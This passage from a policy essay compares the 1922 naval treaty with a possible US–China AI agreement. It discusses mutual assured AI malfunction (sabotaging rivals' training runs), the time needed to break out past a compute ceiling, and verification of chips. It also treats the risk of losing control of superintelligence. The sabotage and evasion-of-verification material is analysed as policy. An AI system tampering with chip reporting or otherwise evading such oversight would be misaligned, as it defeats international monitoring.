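With *W* = 100 and *Q* = 50, a government should stop if the chance of losing control exceeds 25 per cent for *D* = 100, or 4.5 per cent for *D* = 1,000. The shared danger therefore gives both governments a strong reason to make an agreement they trust, but no reason to hold back alone.

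Mahmood calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it knew the other would stop. The calculation instead supports a view that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) attributes to Katzke and Futerman, that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to stop if it could be sure the other would stop too. AI may therefore be better suited to an agreement than battleships were, since building battleships strained a country's budget but did not threaten its survival. However, the calculation assumes that both countries are equally likely to lose control, and a government that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to race.

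### The threat of sabotage

If one naval power cheated, the others could only protest, confer or build more ships. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI rivals already have a stronger response. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might dominate them or lose control of the system, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would not try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

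The sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the last step as physical strikes on chips and on the power supplies that training depends on. To limit escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the two sides to communicate, watch each other's projects and build data centres far from cities.

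The 1922 treaty removed the temptation to attack a rival early, whereas MAIM relies on that temptation for enforcement. Naval history has an older, discouraging precedent for such early attacks. In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen and seized neutral Denmark's fleet to keep it from Napoleon, and Denmark then joined the war on his side.

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) have mostly attacked its comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened, which gives nuclear deterrence a clear red line that AI progress lacks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that MAIM does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated trigger and a believable commitment to respond. Mazarr adds that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after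 an attack, whereas MAIM depends on attacking first.

Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could probably block the attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let foreign governments spy on projects and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies learned to stop covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

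False alarms would be a problem even with good intelligence. Suppose that in any three-month period there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has started a project dangerous enough to attack. If spies detect 90 per cent of such projects and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the periods without one, real alarms will occur in 4.5 per cent of periods and false ones in 9.5 per cent, so about two alarms in three will be false. The American false alarm over Japan's Pacific islands mainly damaged trust, but a similar mistake under MAIM could start a war.

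Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would tolerate a rival turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone approves of it, so the useful question is how to make it safer. They are probably right that the motive exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. But a motive for attack does not by itself deter both sides from racing. The United States and China are both openly trying to build more capable AI, and Mazarr sees no sign that fear of sabotage is affecting either of them.

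Two RAND proposals would replace threats with protection. Mazarr suggests that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each spread out and harden its own data centres and infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI made possible, without trying to win the race or slow it. Distance gave the naval powers this kind of security by denial, but governments would have to build it for AI, and nobody knows what defences would be enough.

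### Breakout time

Seven years passed between Japan's notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and the completion of *Yamato* in December 1941. Other countries could have used that time to build, but did not use it well.

An AI developer can build a data centre much faster than a navy could build a battleship. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed its first 100,000 chips at a data centre in Memphis in 122 days, although it saved time by using an existing factory building. The largest new sites usually take more than a year because they need new power supplies, but that is still faster than building a battleship. More importantly, a country breaking a limit on training may not need to build anything. The 1922 treaty made governments destroy their surplus ships, but a limit on training leaves the chips in place, where they can be used for a larger training run.

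How long a forbidden run would take depends on its size and on the number of chips:

time = operations needed / (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

The table uses the H100's speed of 990 trillion operations a second and assumes that developers achieve 40 per cent of it. The first column of times is for a run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. The other two are for runs 100 and 1,000 times larger.

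| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

With 100,000 chips, a developer could reach the ceiling in a working day. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get to any large group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, by which time the run could be over. Crossing the ceiling would not in itself produce superintelligence, since developers have already trained models above it. But a run 100 times larger would take only a month on the same chips.

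The number of chips in one place therefore matters as much as the limit on training. If a treaty broke up the largest groups of chips so that no more than 1,000 could work together, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take eight years, longer than Japan took to complete *Yamato* after giving notice that it would leave the naval treaty. Developers could get around this restriction by learning to train one model across many sites.

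Two years' notice would also matter more in AI than it did for navies. McGuire puts American companies six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, so the notice period would be at least twice as long as the lead. Japan lost little by announcing its plans, because no battleship could be ready soon anyway. A government that hoped to win an AI race by surprise would lose its main advantage by giving notice, so it would be more tempted to cheat.

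The threat of a renewed race, which discouraged cheating on battleships, would also be weaker for AI. That threat deters cheating only if the victim can still respond after the breach. If a breakout took a month and its result was decisive, the victim would have no chance to punish it. Otherwise, the victim could start its own large training run, a much faster response than any navy could make.

### Watching data centres and chips

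Battleships were easy to count but hard to weigh, and AI hardware is similar. Large data centres are hard to hide, and companies often announce them. Scher points out that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. New chips also come from very few places, as heavy guns and armour plate did in the 1920s. Scher estimated in August 2025 that about three factories made the main component of all the world's AI chips, and argued that inspectors could track everything that left them.

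China's own chip production complicates this count. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 differ by a factor of four, while no naval attaché of the 1930s misjudged the number of Japan's battleships by that much. Small groups of chips are even harder to find. The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, partly because few individuals own hardware that costs about $500,000. By the calculation above, 16 such chips would need five years to reach the main ceiling. But the draft sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, which 16 chips could reach in six months.

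Inspectors who had found the chips would still need to know what the chips were doing. Scher describes three approaches:

- **Reports from the chips themselves.** Chips could record what work they do. This would give the most detail, but a government that owned the chips might tamper with them, and current ones are not secure enough to prevent it.
- **Slow connections between groups of chips.** Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange a great deal of data, while answering users' questions does not. Limiting the connections would therefore hinder training but leave most ordinary uses alone.
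- **Repeating part of the work.** The owner would declare what each chip had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample elsewhere to see whether the results matched.

Scher says research on all of these is at an early stage and considers checks on a research ban one of the weakest parts of the plan.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better technology may not solve the problem of verification, because AI worsens the trade-off between proof and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. Better AI would help inspectors find violations in a data centre's records, but it would also help them work out how a rival trains its models. The rival would want to reveal less, which would leave more doubt and lead politicians at home to demand more proof.

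Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Inspections were at issue because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley suggests a similarly modest start for AI, in which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance but not limit them. Even this would appeal to the leading country only if it did not expect to turn its lead into a lasting monopoly.

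In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Civilian and military AI often look identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. That would help with AI weapons but not with superintelligence, which would be dangerous even in a civilian data centre.

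The naval treaties lasted without inspectors because violations such as overweight cruisers did not matter much. With AI, outsiders can see the buildings and power lines but not the algorithms or the purpose of a training run, and those may decide who wins. This difference is the best argument for R Street's warning about hidden cheating, although its naval example is a country that left the treaties openly.

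### The claim that unequal states have never agreed

Mahmood wrote in Pakistan's *Express Tribune* on 2 November 2026 that past arms control succeeded because it "regulated power between equals". According to Mahmood, no two states of unequal strength have ever agreed to regulate a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other state's development.

The claim comes almost word for word from McGuire's 24 September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the column does not mention. But McGuire says no agreement constrained the trailing state "before that state had concluded the race was lost". Mahmood includes a version of this condition one sentence earlier but drops it from the claim that there is no example.

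The Washington treaty refutes the claim if the exception is dropped. The United States and Japan were unequal, their governments believed that battleships decided wars at sea, and the treaty stopped Japan from building the fleet it had planned. The treaty also counts against the generalisation in Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons of little military value.

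Japan fits McGuire's full version much better, since Katō Tomosaburō had already given up on winning a building race. McGuire's closest Cold War example is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. After Mikhail Gorbachev concluded that the Soviet Union could not afford to keep competing, it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

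But Japan also shows that such a conclusion may not last. Katō Kanji never accepted it, and once his allies controlled the navy, Japan left the treaty. If McGuire's strategy persuaded today's Chinese leaders that they could not catch up, the agreement would still depend on their successors believing the same.

The other half of McGuire's claim, that no agreement has made the leader give up its overall advantage, is harder to reconcile with the 1922 treaty. Britain had the largest battle fleet and accepted parity with the United States. McGuire could answer that Britain was about to lose its lead anyway. But in that case the United States was the real leader, and it gave up the larger lead it would have gained from its building programme, assuming Congress would have paid to finish the ships.

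McGuire limits his survey to agreements between two countries, which excludes the five-power treaty but not the Anglo-German agreement of 1935. Hitler accepted its 35 per cent ratio without giving up on future competition, so the agreement meets the wording of McGuire's test. But the limit on surface ships barely constrained Hitler, because Germany never reached it.

The recent record supports McGuire more clearly. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) called an agreement limiting only American and Chinese nuclear weapons "effectively impossible", because the United States had about 3,800 active warheads and China perhaps fewer than 300. Only Beijing could have accepted parity. The warhead ratio was about 13:1, close to current estimates of the American lead in compute.
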